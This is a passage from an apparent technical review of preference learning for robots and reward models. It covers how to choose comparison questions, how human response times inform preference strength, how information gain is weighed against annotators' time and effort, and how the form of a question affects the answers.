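A pair with the maximum on one measure and zero on the other scores 2, while a pair with 0.5 on both scores 2.25, so the formula slightly favours a balance. But it only rewards differences in performance, so two skills that look very different but seem equally good get no credit for being distinct. A question about a trade-off may compare two such skills.

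In a test in the paper, people's choices matched the true reward less often when the two clips' rewards were more similar. The paper also contains a proof that selecting by disagreement favours pairs with similar rewards. The proof assumes that each reward model makes independent errors on the two clips. That assumption is plausible for clips that look different but earn similar rewards, but it is wrong for near-duplicates, because a model will make nearly the same error on both.

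S-EPOA beat several earlier methods on most of its tasks, but only with a scripted annotator. This annotator picks at random, rather than skipping, when the full recordings the clips come from have nearly equal rewards, so its errors occur in the kind of pair that S-EPOA is designed to avoid. A person would see only the clips, which might differ clearly even if the full recordings are equally good.

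SENIOR instead selects clips by movement. It favors clips in which the robot's hand moves around over clips in which it stays in one place, then pairs clips whose main directions of movement differ. This seems a sensible guess about what people can compare, and it requires no earlier answers. However, it captures little of the difference in speed or force between clips that follow the same path.

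On six simulated tasks with doors, windows and handles, Ni and colleagues used SENIOR to raise the average success rate of one existing method from 54% to 97%. Part of this gain came from a separate change to how the robot explores. The rest must have come from more useful questions, because their scripted annotator always chose the clip with the higher reward, however small the difference, which made every question equally easy to answer. Making 10% of the answers wrong greatly reduced performance, so easier questions could bring a further benefit, but Ni and colleagues didn't test whether people find SENIOR's questions easier.

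## What does the time a person takes to answer add?

A learner that records only which option a person picked does not use the time they took to pick it. Measuring this time takes no extra effort from the person, and psychologists have long observed that people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Response time may therefore be informative even when a question is so easy that the choice itself reveals little.

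### Evidence that builds up to a decision

The standard account of this link is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to commit:

1. The person takes in the options. This takes a fixed non-decision time, during which no evidence builds up.
2. A running total of evidence starts at zero. It fluctuates at random but drifts towards the option the person values more, at a speed equal to the gap in value $u$.
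3. When the total reaches a barrier at $+a$, the person picks option A. If it reaches the opposite barrier at $-a$ first, they pick B.

In the full model, the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time can vary from one trial to the next. The simplified EZ version holds them fixed, which gives short formulas for the chance of picking A and for the average decision time:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2au}} \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

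Here $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and the average time is $a^2$ when the gap is zero. The first formula is Bradley–Terry with $\beta = 2a$, so ignoring the times gives the usual choice model. The rationality parameter $\beta$ can therefore be interpreted as a measure of caution. A more cautious person has a higher barrier, so they wait for more evidence and answer more slowly and more consistently.

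If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is $\tanh(au)$. Dividing it by the average time leaves

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = \frac{u}{a}$$

With a barrier of 1, a person with a gap of 2 picks the better option 98% of the time and takes 0.48 time units on average. Dividing the average choice, 0.96, by the average time gives 2, which is the gap. With a gap of 0.2, they pick the better option 60% of the time and take 0.99 units on average. The average choice is then 0.197, and the same division gives 0.2.

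This works for averages, but a single decision time is weak evidence. At a gap of 0.2, its standard deviation is 0.80 units, so people sometimes answer quickly even when they hardly care.

### Why times help most on easy questions

Suppose the plate robot's owner answers the same easy question 100 times. If the gap is 2, they should pick the better option about 98 times, and if it is 4, almost every time. The choices hardly distinguish a strong preference from one twice as strong. But the average time to answer falls from 0.48 to 0.25 units.

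The table shows how much one answer contributes to an estimate of the gap, measured as Fisher information, with a barrier of 1:

| Gap in value | Better option chosen | Average decision time | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

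Response times add almost no information on the hardest question. At a gap of 2, they increase the information about sevenfold, and at a gap of 4, they provide nearly all of it.

Knowing the decision time weakens the case for asking questions where the options are nearly equal. In the wine glass example, the choice alone was most informative when the reaches differed by 24 cm. If the learner also knows the exact decision time, the information from that question rises from 0.44 to 1.0. For the 60 cm question, which the owner answers the same way almost every time, it rises from 0.09 to 3.0. Under this model, the information keeps growing as the gap widens, so the easiest question is also the most informative.

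Such extreme questions would not work with real measurements. On a very easy question, people spend nearly all the recorded time seeing the options and responding, and a small error in subtracting this non-decision time can be larger than the decision time that remains.

### Finding a favourite snack

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* presents a learning method based on the ratio of choice to time. The software asks each question several times, divides the average choice by the average time, and fits the weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression. It repeats this in rounds, dropping the options that look worst after each one, until one option is left or the time allowed for questions runs out.

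The researchers used three existing datasets of people choosing food. In one, 42 participants chose between gambles over two food items. In another, 31 compared snacks with a fixed reference snack, and in the third, 39 chose between two snacks. The researchers fitted a diffusion model to each participant's recorded choices and response times. They then used the fitted models to generate all the answers in the learning experiment, with 300 simulated runs per participant for each method and time limit.

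On all three datasets, the software picked the wrong favourite less often when it used both choices and response times than when it used choices alone. A third method, which used only choices and concentrated on close calls, did worst. Close calls take longer to answer, so fewer fit into the time allowed, and the software has to estimate which questions are close before it knows the person's preferences. In a separate simulation without either obstacle, concentrating on close calls helped a choice-only learner when preferences were moderately strong, but the learner that also used times still did better.

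The simulated participants followed the same formulas that the method uses, so the experiment shows how much response times add if the EZ model is right, for people with realistic levels of caution. It doesn't show that software could find real participants' favourites from their actual response times.

### Questions that people answer only once

Datasets for language models usually contain one answer per pair, so there is no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, train a model to predict the average time for each pair instead. Simply dividing by this prediction would carry any error in it straight into the reward model, so they first fit a rough reward model to the choices and then train the final one to minimise

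$$\left(Y - (T - \hat{t})\,\tilde{r} - r\,\hat{t}\right)^2$$

averaged over all answers. $Y$ is the choice, coded as ±1, $T$ the recorded decision time, $\hat{t}$ the predicted average time, $\tilde{r}$ the gap according to the rough model, and $r$ the gap that the final model is learning. The term in the middle corrects for the error in the predicted time.

Suppose the true gap is 2, the barrier is 1, the predicted time is 10% too long, and the rough model estimates the gap as 1.6. Dividing the average choice by the predicted time gives 1.82. With enough data, minimising the corrected formula gives 1.96. The remaining error is the rough model's error multiplied by the relative error in the time, so it is small if either error is small.

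Sawarni and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially as preferences get stronger. If the estimate also uses response times, the error grows only polynomially. All their experiments use simulated response times. The most realistic one uses Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts. An existing model, PickScore, scored each image, and the diffusion model of decision-making turned the differences in score into choices and times. Training on both gave more accurate scores and better picks than training on choices alone.

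In another simulation, the researchers varied the barrier and did not give the learner its value. Training on response times as well as choices reduced the squared error of the learned rewards by 29% to 50% compared with training on choices alone, and the reduction was larger at higher barriers. The loss from picking the worse option fell by only 14% to 20%, and the uncorrected formula did almost as well on that measure. Response times therefore helped more with estimating how much better one option is than with picking the better one. The size of the difference matters more when, for example, the robot has to decide whether a faster reach is worth a small risk of breaking the plate.

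### When people want different things

Both methods assume that the answers come from one person or from people with the same preferences. Suppose instead that many anonymous people with different preferences compare two responses from a language model, A and B. In this invented example, 70% of them prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 3 units, so B is better on average by 0.2 units. With a barrier of 1, 62% of the answers favour A. The result would be the same if everyone preferred A by 0.24 units, so choices alone can't be used to tell which response is better on average, however many people answer.

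The times contain a clue, because the minority who care a lot answer faster. But dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't exploit it properly, and in this example suggests that A is better by 0.37. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give each answer a weight that depends on its time, count it as positive for A and negative for B, and take the average. With a barrier of 1, their formula gives these weights:

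| Decision time | Weight of the answer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | almost 0 |

They prove that this average approaches the true average gap, −0.2 in the example, even if each person answers only one question, anonymously. The formula uses the barrier's height, which they estimate from how rare very fast answers are, because evidence seldom reaches a high barrier quickly.

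The method performed as well as a version that was given the barrier in advance, on both synthetic data and a dataset of choices between payments at different dates. Estimates based only on choices settled on a biased value no matter how much data they used.

The proof depends on everyone having the same barrier, which puts different people's preferences on one scale. If some people are more cautious, the method will treat their slowness as indifference and give their preferences less weight. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for unequal barriers and for non-decision time. Careless answers could also be a problem, because a person who clicks at random after 0.05 units gets over a hundred times the weight of someone who thinks for a full unit. Random clicks cancel out on average, but a few of them can make the estimate very noisy, and if hurried people favour the option on the left,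 their clicks will bias it.

### Long texts, distraction and personal pace

People also answer slowly because a text is long, their phone rings, or they are slow at everything. Shubatt and Yang found that complicated trade-offs take time too. If the plate robot's owner strongly prefers one reach but has to weigh speed, height and distance to see it, a learner that relies on response times will underestimate the preference.

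In the food experiments, the researchers accounted for personal pace by giving each participant a separate barrier and non-decision time. When preparing one dataset, they also discarded times below 200 milliseconds or more than five standard deviations above the mean. They acknowledge that paid online workers may not stay focused, and suggest using eye-tracking to identify answers people gave while looking elsewhere. In their simulations, the software did nearly as well when it used the total response time without subtracting the non-decision time. But each participant's non-decision time was the same for every question, which is plausible for snacks but much less so for texts of different lengths.

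Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text, and they show that a small error in estimating it has only a minor effect on the learned reward. They also cap very long times, because some of their proofs require a limit on how much any single answer can count. The cap would also limit the effect of an interruption, though it isn't meant as a remedy for distraction. Their method assumes that everyone has the same barrier, so it doesn't directly correct for differences in people's pace.

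#### Ranking answers instead of timing them

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact formula linking time to preference with the weaker assumption that, among comparable answers, a faster one tends to mean a stronger preference. The method sorts answers into groups, such as those one annotator gave on texts of similar length, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. Training then favours reward models in which faster answers have larger gaps in value between the options. An annotator who takes twice as long over every answer produces the same ranking, and an hour-long break during one answer only moves that answer to last in its group.

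Suppose an annotator answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. A reward model could assign a gap of 2 to the first and 0.5 to the second, or the reverse. Bradley–Terry scores both assignments equally, since they give the observed choices the same joint probability. ResponseRank's formula makes the observed choices and ranking about three times as probable under the first assignment. If a group contains only one answer, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a dataset can mix answers with and without times.

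In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues gave each group of answers its own random pace. ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data, depending on how noisy the times were. A method that fitted the times directly and ignored differences in pace did worse than one that used no times.

The researchers then tested ResponseRank on real annotation times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language models' responses, with four annotations for each pair. ResponseRank performed poorly, even though it compared only answers from the same annotator and took text length into account. The researchers suspect the annotation procedure, because workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the responses by category and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. A dataset that times only the choice might give a better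 result, but this has not been tested.

The same method did improve on Bradley–Terry when it ranked pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points, and the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary reward model. Ranking pairs by whether annotators said their preference was slight or clear gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Knowing the strength of a preference can therefore help with language-model data, but measuring agreement takes far more work than recording response time, since several people have to answer every question.

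## How should information be weighed against the person's time and effort?

A rule that selects questions only to maximise information gain ignores differences in the time and effort they take to answer. Comparing two short clips may take five seconds, while comparing two essays may take five minutes. A designer who wants to respect people's time needs a way to weigh how much the learner would gain from an answer against the effort of giving it.

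### Subtract, divide or set a budget

Suppose the plate robot can show its owner either two short clips, which take 5 seconds to compare and yield 0.3 bits of information, or two long clips, which take 20 seconds and yield 0.7 bits. These numbers are invented.

One approach is for the designer to assign the owner's time a value in bits per second. The robot then asks the question with the highest $I(Q) - c(Q)$, where $I$ is the information gain and $c$ is the value of the time the question takes. At 0.01 bits per second, the short clips score 0.25 and the long ones 0.5, so the robot shows the long clips. At 0.04, the scores are 0.1 and −0.1, so it shows the short ones. Above 0.06, neither pair is worth the owner's time. This approach therefore suits a robot that has to decide for itself whether to interrupt someone, but it only works if the designer can choose a sensible value for that person's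 time.

If the robot ranks questions by information gained per second, it doesn't need to decide how much information would justify a second of the person's time. The short clips yield 0.06 bits per second and the long ones 0.035, so the robot shows the short ones. This rule suits a paid annotator who will work for an hour anyway, because time spent on one question would otherwise go to another. However, it gives the robot no reason to stop asking, since any question that provides some information has a positive rate.

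The third option is to fix a budget and choose the questions that yield the most information within it. The robot should show long clips if the owner has agreed to answer ten questions, but mostly short ones if the owner has agreed to ten minutes. Near the end of the ten minutes, a long pair may be better. Suppose 20 seconds remain and only one short pair and one long pair are available. A robot that chooses by bits per second shows the short pair first and then has no time for the long one, so it gains 0.3 bits instead of the 0.7 it could have gained from the long pair.

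Subtracting a penalty for time and dividing by time agree on whether a question is worth asking, because the net score is positive exactly when the question yields more bits per second than the penalty subtracts, but they can disagree on which question to ask. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per second, the long clips have a higher net score than one pair of short clips. However, four short pairs take the same 20 seconds and would net 1.0 bit if each still yielded 0.3. A robot that subtracts the penalty and looks only one question ahead will choose the long clips.

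### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues chose subtraction in 2019, and derived a stopping rule from it. In their version, $c(Q)$ can stand for the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot should stop when even the best available question has a negative score. Their proof runs as follows:

1. The information from a series of questions is what the first one yields, plus what the second adds to it, and so on.
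2. Each later question adds at most what it would yield if the robot asked it now, because of diminishing returns.
3. No question has a higher score now than the best one, $Q^*$. A series of $k+1$ questions can therefore score at most $k+1$ times as much:

$$I_{\text{series}} - c_{\text{series}} \leq (k+1)\,[I(Q^*) - c(Q^*)]$$

If the bracket is negative, every series of questions loses more than it gains. If it is positive, the robot can ask that one question, stop, and expect a net gain.

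The second step is a problem because diminishing returns can fail when the robot chooses each question based on earlier answers. For this reason, Bıyık and colleagues withdrew their guarantee for asking one question at a time in 2020, but they repeated the proof of the stopping rule unchanged.

An invented case shows how the rule can fail. The owner cares about either the arm's speed or its height, and wants either more or less of it, with all four possibilities equally likely. The owner always answers a comparison on the attribute they care about according to their preference, and answers a comparison on the other at random. Since the robot doesn't know which attribute matters, either comparison is worth 0.5 bits. Asking the owner which attribute matters is also worth 0.5 bits, because they answer correctly 89% of the time. If the time and effort of answering each question count as 0.6 bits,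 the robot stops under the rule, since no single question is worth that much. But if the robot asks which attribute matters and then shows a comparison on the attribute the owner named, that comparison is worth 0.89 bits. Together the two questions yield 1.39 bits, which is more than the 1.2 bits counted for the owner's time and effort.

In cases like this the rule makes the robot stop too early. The rule can't make the robot stop too late by its own measure, because the converse half of the proof doesn't depend on diminishing returns. The robot can also stop too early if either of two other assumptions in the proof fails. The first is that the software has found the best question, but a search over randomly generated pairs, as in the simulations, may miss it. The second is that later questions take at least as much time and effort as earlier ones, but people often get faster with practice.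 Fatigue doesn't weaken the argument, since it makes later questions even less worth asking.

A more basic assumption is that every bit of information is equally valuable. Narrowing the estimate of the owner's ideal speed from a range of 4 metres per second to a range of 2 gains one bit. Narrowing it from 4 centimetres per second to 2 also gains one bit, though the owner would never notice the difference. In practice the robot seldom gets that far, because the owner can't answer such fine questions reliably, and the expected information no longer justifies the effort of answering. The robot then stops because the answers have become noisy, whether or not it has learned enough.

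In tests with 100 simulated people on each of four tasks, the rule ended the questioning close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest, whether questions had equal or varying costs. So series of questions like the one above were probably rare or unimportant in those tasks. The simulations don't show whether a real person would have wanted to stop at that point.

### A discount for differences in one feature

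For the simulations with varying costs, Bıyık and colleagues wrote a cost that favours pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in one feature, on the grounds that such pairs may be easier to interpret. Let $\Psi_i$ be the difference between the two trajectories on feature $i$, and let $i^*$ be the feature on which they differ most. Then

$$c(Q) = \epsilon - |\Psi_{i^*}| + \max_{j \neq i^*} |\Psi_j|$$

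Each question's penalty is $\epsilon$ minus the amount by which the largest difference between its two options exceeds the second largest. If two reaches differ by 3 units in speed and by at most 0.5 in anything else, the penalty falls by at least 2.5. If they differ by 3 in speed and 2.5 in height, it falls by 0.5.

The idea fits Shubatt and Yang's ratio, which predicts that options are easiest to compare when they differ on a single attribute. But the formula gives ease so much weight that it can outweigh any difference in information. The researchers scaled each feature to have a standard deviation of one under random behaviour, then subtracted these units directly from bits. A choice between two trajectories can yield at most one bit, while the discounts in the example differ by 2. The robot would therefore choose the first pair even if the person's answer were certain in advance and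 the second pair would yield a full bit. More generally, the robot will only pick a pair whose discount is within one unit of the largest in its collection. Multiplying the discount by a small factor would restore the balance, but the researchers would have to choose that factor.

The researchers set $\epsilon$ based on when learning levelled off. For each of 100 simulated people, they waited until the learner's estimate had barely changed over three questions in a row, and recorded the $\epsilon$ that would have made the stopping rule end the session there. They averaged these values and used the result on 100 new simulated people. This is a reasonable way to avoid asking questions that no longer help, but it doesn't take anyone's time or effort into account. They also tested the discount only on simulated people, who can't find a question confusing, so it is still unknown whether it makes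 questions easier for real people.

### Fewest questions or least time?

Measuring how many seconds answers take allows a more direct test. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained software to tell words with positive connotations from words with negative ones, and compared three ways of asking about them. An annotator could label a single word, choose the most positive or most negative word from a set and label it, or rank a whole set and mark where the positive words end. The software models a choice with a Bradley–Terry-type formula extended to more than two options, and treats a ranking as a series of such choices.

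The table shows what it took to reach 75% accuracy with each type of question when the software chose the words. The figures in the last two columns come from multiplying and dividing the published ones.

| Question | Most it can yield | Time per question | Questions needed | Total time | Most bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min | 0.23 |
| Choose one of four and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min | 0.46 |
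| Rank four and mark the boundary | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min | 0.40 |

Ranking needs less than half as many questions as choosing, but it takes slightly longer overall. A designer who counted only questions would pick ranking, which is more laborious and saves no time.

These totals combine two sources. The numbers of questions come from simulated annotators, which drew a score for each word from a distribution based on real people's ratings. They never tired, and they judged a word as reliably in a ranking as on its own. The times come from a crowd study in which 101 people answered questions about sets of two to eight words. Nobody in that study labelled words one at a time. The figure of 4.4 seconds matches the average of the times predicted for a set of one by the fitted formulas for choosing and ranking, so it is probably an extrapolation. If people could label a word in less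 than 2.3 seconds, labelling would be the fastest of the three methods. That seems possible, since they would have only one word to read and two buttons to choose between.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues used the measured times to choose questions by expected bits per second. By this measure, the best number of words to choose from was three. Software learned more per question when people chose from ten words than from three, but less per minute. Ranking yielded more bits per second than choosing for sets of the same size, and kept improving up to ten words, the largest size they considered. They report that their approach cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labelling. However, the crowd study did not time rankings of as many as ten words.

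For sets of four, ranking has the higher estimated rate in bits per second, but choosing reached 75% accuracy about four minutes sooner. That gap is small, and it rests on ten simulation runs and on average times. Still, the two measures can disagree, because bits per second measure how fast the software learns about its classifier in general, which may differ from how fast it gets better at the task.

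#### What predicts the time

To predict how long a question would take, the researchers used only its type and the number of words:

$$t_{\text{choose}} = 4.01 + 0.63\,n \qquad t_{\text{rank}} = -0.32 + 4.41\,n$$

Each extra word adds about two thirds of a second to the time needed for a choice and more than four seconds for a ranking. The formulas based on word count fit the average times closely but predict the time for any one answer poorly, because word count explains 11% of the variation in choosing times and 37% in ranking times.

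The researchers also checked whether difficulty affected the time people took. They expected their software to begin with easy words and move on to borderline ones, so they timed questions from the start of training, from around the 200th question and from around the 1,000th. The stage of training had no significant effect on the time after they accounted for the number of words (p = 0.90). This is only limited evidence that difficulty doesn't matter, because the test compared stages of training rather than easy and hard sets. If the software picked words of similar difficulty throughout, the times would match even if hard sets slow people down. Other experiments have found that people take longer when the options are close or the trade-offs are complicated.

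The crowd study also offers weak evidence that response times understate the burden of ranking. The researchers included five obvious questions of each type, such as one about "amazing" and "rejection", and removed the data of anyone who got one wrong. They kept answers from 83 people for choosing but only 63 for ranking. More people seem to have made mistakes when ranking, and the published times exclude those people.

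#### When the options take time to view

The results depend on how quickly people can take in a word. Suppose instead that the options are ten-second clips, that labelling a clip or choosing a favourite from four takes one second after watching, and that ranking four clips takes ten. If the numbers of questions in the table still applied, labelling would take 4.0 hours, choosing 5.3 and ranking 2.7. Choosing goes from the fastest method to the slowest because the person has to watch four clips to give one short answer, whereas ranking the same four clips provides more information.

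In the simulations, larger sets brought less extra information when annotators were less reliable at telling similar words apart. A designer therefore needs timings and error rates from the actual task before choosing a type of question. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues repeated the comparison with landscape photographs, where ranking reached 63% accuracy with 84% fewer questions than labelling, but they didn't time anyone judging photographs.

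### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

A robot can also ask its owner to demonstrate a reach by steering the arm, to correct a reach it has proposed, or to call the proposed reach good or bad. A demonstration takes more work than a comparison but can carry far more information. If the software treats the demonstration as a choice among 1,000 possible trajectories, it could in principle provide almost 10 bits.

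In their 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues argued that robots should collect demonstrations first. A demonstration is equally useful whenever the person gives it, because the robot has no say in its content. But the robot chooses its comparisons, and it can choose better ones after seeing the demonstration. This argument is sound for a single comparison. For a longer series, the proof assumes that picking the question that looks best at each step gives at least as much information as any other series, which isn't guaranteed. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, putting the demonstration first gave consistently but only slightly better results.

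In another of their simulations, one demonstration and ten comparisons taught the learner as much as 30 comparisons alone on the driving task, 35 on a spacecraft-landing task and 20 on the Fetch arm. One demonstration thus replaced roughly 10 to 25 comparisons. If a comparison takes five seconds, a demonstration saves time if it takes less than about one to two minutes, depending on the task.

But those demonstrations came from a planning algorithm that knew the true reward. In the Fetch study where one participant had asked for clearer queries, many people struggled to steer the real arm from a keyboard. Participants preferred the system that used one demonstration and 15 comparisons to one that used five demonstrations, and thought the resulting robot did the task better. But they did not rate the combined system as significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting around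 45 seconds for the software to generate each comparison. Over 15 comparisons, that adds up to about 11 minutes.

Counting only the time spent answering would leave out those 11 minutes. If a person takes ten seconds to answer, a question that takes 45 seconds to compute has to yield five and a half times as much information as one that is ready at once. A quick search for a decent question may therefore serve the person better than a slow search for the best one. Waiting also changes the exchange rate above. If the person waits 45 seconds before each five-second answer, a demonstration that replaces 10 to 25 comparisons saves 8 to 21 minutes.

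#### Letting the software pick the type

With a fixed order, the designer has to decide how many demonstrations to ask for. In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023), the software decides which type of help to ask for before every question. It treats all four types as choices from a set. In a demonstration, the person picks one trajectory out of everything the robot could do from its current position, while in a comparison they pick one of two. This lets the software measure the information from all four types in bits. It finds the most informative question of each type and then compares those four questions.

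When all types of question were treated as requiring equal effort, the software asked for one demonstration in most tasks and then switched to comparisons, much as Bıyık and colleagues had recommended. In a task without demonstrations, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions before switching to comparisons. The best choice also depended on the robot's situation, since a second demonstration from the same starting position is likely to resemble the first and add little information. In simulated tests, the method learned better on average than software limited to one type of question. It also did better than a version of the earlier method that always began with three demonstrations, but that version chose its comparisons by volume removal, which would have worsened its results anyway.

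Fitzgerald and colleagues scored the effort of giving a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and a verdict of good or bad at 5. When the software took these scores into account, it requested many more verdicts. The researchers offer the numbers only as an example and did not measure them.

They also divided the gain by the logarithm of the effort rather than the effort itself. A demonstration takes four times as much effort as a verdict, but the logarithm is only 1.9 times as large, so the rule favors demonstrations much more than a plain ratio would. The result also depends on the unit of effort. Suppose a demonstration would yield 1.5 times as many bits as a verdict. If the efforts are measured as 20 and 5, the software asks for the verdict. In units a tenth the size, the same efforts become 200 and 50, and the software asks for the demonstration. A plain ratio of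 bits to effort would lead to the same choice in any unit.

The information gains are also uncertain, because the software used the same rationality parameter for all four types. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues had set the parameter for demonstrations to a fiftieth of its value for comparisons. The lower value seems more realistic for an arm that people find hard to steer, and treating demonstrations as equally reliable would overstate how much information they provide for the effort they take.

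### Measuring the burden

Time is the easiest part of the person's burden to record, and software can predict it before asking a question. But it doesn't distinguish ten relaxed seconds from ten tiring ones. Workload questionnaires are meant to measure that difference. In the best known, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. They usually fill it in after a whole task, so it can help a designer compare two methods, but it doesn't show how much effort the next question will take. Designers could train a model to predict that effort from ratings given after each question, like those on the seven-point scale that Bıyık and colleagues used. These ratings also add to the burden, since the person has to answer two questions each time.

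Measuring effort in money allows comparisons between people whose time has different prices, such as crowdworkers and doctors. For people on the same hourly wage, money ranks questions exactly as time does. The participants in Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' study earned \$12.23 an hour on average, so reaching 75% accuracy would cost about \$19 by labelling, \$10 by choosing and \$11 by ranking. A flat payment per answer changes the order. Ranking takes people 8% more time than choosing, but it would then cost the buyer 41% as much because people do more work for each payment.

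### Setting the exchange rate

With any of these measures, a designer who subtracts the person's time and effort from the information gained must decide how many bits of information one second, one dollar or one questionnaire point is worth. Dividing the information by the time and effort avoids that decision as long as somebody else decides when to stop asking questions, which can be the person answering them.

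Another way around it is to use ease only to break ties. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) describes software that finds errors in a set of logical statements by asking a user what should be true. When several questions are equally informative, the paper suggests asking the one with the fewest logical connectives and quantifiers, words such as "and", "not" and "every". For a robot, the equivalent might be the question with the shortest clips or the fewest differing features. Exact ties are rare when information gain can take any value, so a designer would have to treat questions as tied if they come within, say, 5% of the best. The robot would then never give up more than 5% of the information, even if another question were much easier.

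To be meaningful, the weight given to a person's time would have to depend on how the answers will be used. Suppose a comparison takes the plate robot's owner ten seconds, and the software estimates that the answer will improve each later reach by an amount worth a tenth of a second of the owner's time. After 100 reaches, the benefit makes up for the time spent answering. A robot that will clear the table for years should therefore ask more questions than one that is there for an evening, even if both are equally uncertain about what the owner wants. Information gain is the same for both robots, so the weight given to the owner's time has to reflect how long each robot will be used.

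## How do the form and wording of a question change the answers?

The way a robot asks a question affects how long people take to answer and how reliably they answer. The plate robot could show its owner two reaches and ask which is better. It could also ask whether distance from the wine glass matters, offer a slider, or wait until the owner has something to say. Several studies, mostly in robotics, have used human participants to compare such alternatives. The studies measured different things, and a form of question that gives more accurate results can be slower or less pleasant to answer.

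### Asking about features

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) compared three kinds of question that a robot can ask while learning a skill. In a label question, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration question, it moves to a starting position and asks the person to show it what to do from there. In a feature question, it asks about one aspect of the task in general, such as whether the angle of a bottle matters.

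To see what people ask when they are the learners, one study first had twelve participants watch videos of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles into a "sandwich", and question the experimenter about them. Each participant asked about 41 questions. Of these, 82% were about features, 14% were about whether an action was correct, and 4% were requests for a demonstration. About four in five were yes-or-no questions. Participants also acted out many of their questions, for example by lowering a block without tilting it while asking if that was allowed.

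A humanoid robot called Simon then put two scripted questions of each kind to 18 participants who were teaching it to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda:

| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who found it the smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Participants who found it the easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Time the robot took to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Time the person took to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |

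The differences in smartness were statistically significant, but those in ease were not. People took about twice as long to answer a feature question as a label question. But Simon had to act out a whole pour before asking for a label, so both kinds of question took about 17 seconds in total. A few participants, none of them native English speakers, didn't understand a feature question until the experimenter repeated it. Without these cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds.

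Quick yes-or-no answers can also be misleading. One participant answered yes to Simon and then wrote in the questionnaire that the motion would work only with a full box of cereal. Another felt that a question about pouring height had no yes-or-no answer because it depended on the situation. Cakmak and Thomaz didn't measure how often such problems led to wrong answers. They also tied each kind of question to one skill, so some of the differences between kinds of question may come from differences between the skills, such as handling cereal or soda.

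A robot can also use a feature question as a follow-up to a comparison. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had a simulated car show two drives, ask which one the person preferred, and then ask which of seven features was most responsible. Their choice model for the follow-up gives the probability that the person names feature $f$:

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta_F\,\omega_f |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_F\,\omega_i |\Delta_i|}}$$

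Here $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the drives on that feature, $\omega_f$ is the weight the person gives it, and $\beta_F$ is their reliability on this kind of question.

The follow-up can make an easy but useless comparison informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reach is one unit faster and one unit safer than another. The plate robot's owner may give speed a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 1, or the reverse, and the robot considers both equally likely. The owner picks the better reach 98% of the time in both cases, so the robot learns nothing about the weights from the choice. But if the robot asks why, and $\beta_F$ is 1, an owner who cares more about speed names speed 88% of the time, and one who cares more about safety names speed 12% of the time. The answer to the follow-up gives the robot an average of 0.47 bits of information about the weights.

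In Basu and colleagues' user study, ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a follow-up. The software learned a reward function from each set. Participants then compared the resulting drives in ten new traffic situations and chose the one learned with follow-ups 74% of the time. They rated the follow-ups as useful (5.8 out of 7) and thought that answering these questions had made them better at comparing drives (6.3). But participants had to give two answers for each comparison with a follow-up, and the researchers held the number of comparisons constant, not the time. The study doesn't show that a minute spent on follow-ups improves the learned drive more than a minute spent on extra comparisons.

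An earlier pilot suggested that follow-ups also make the choices more reliable. The estimated rationality parameter was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a follow-up. For two drives that differ by half a unit in value, this would raise the share of correct choices from 69% to 94%. But with follow-ups, the software also favoured pairs of drives that differed on very few features, and Basu and colleagues suggest that these may have been easier to compare. Researchers would have to show the same pairs with and without the follow-up to separate the two explanations.

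### Sliders instead of choices

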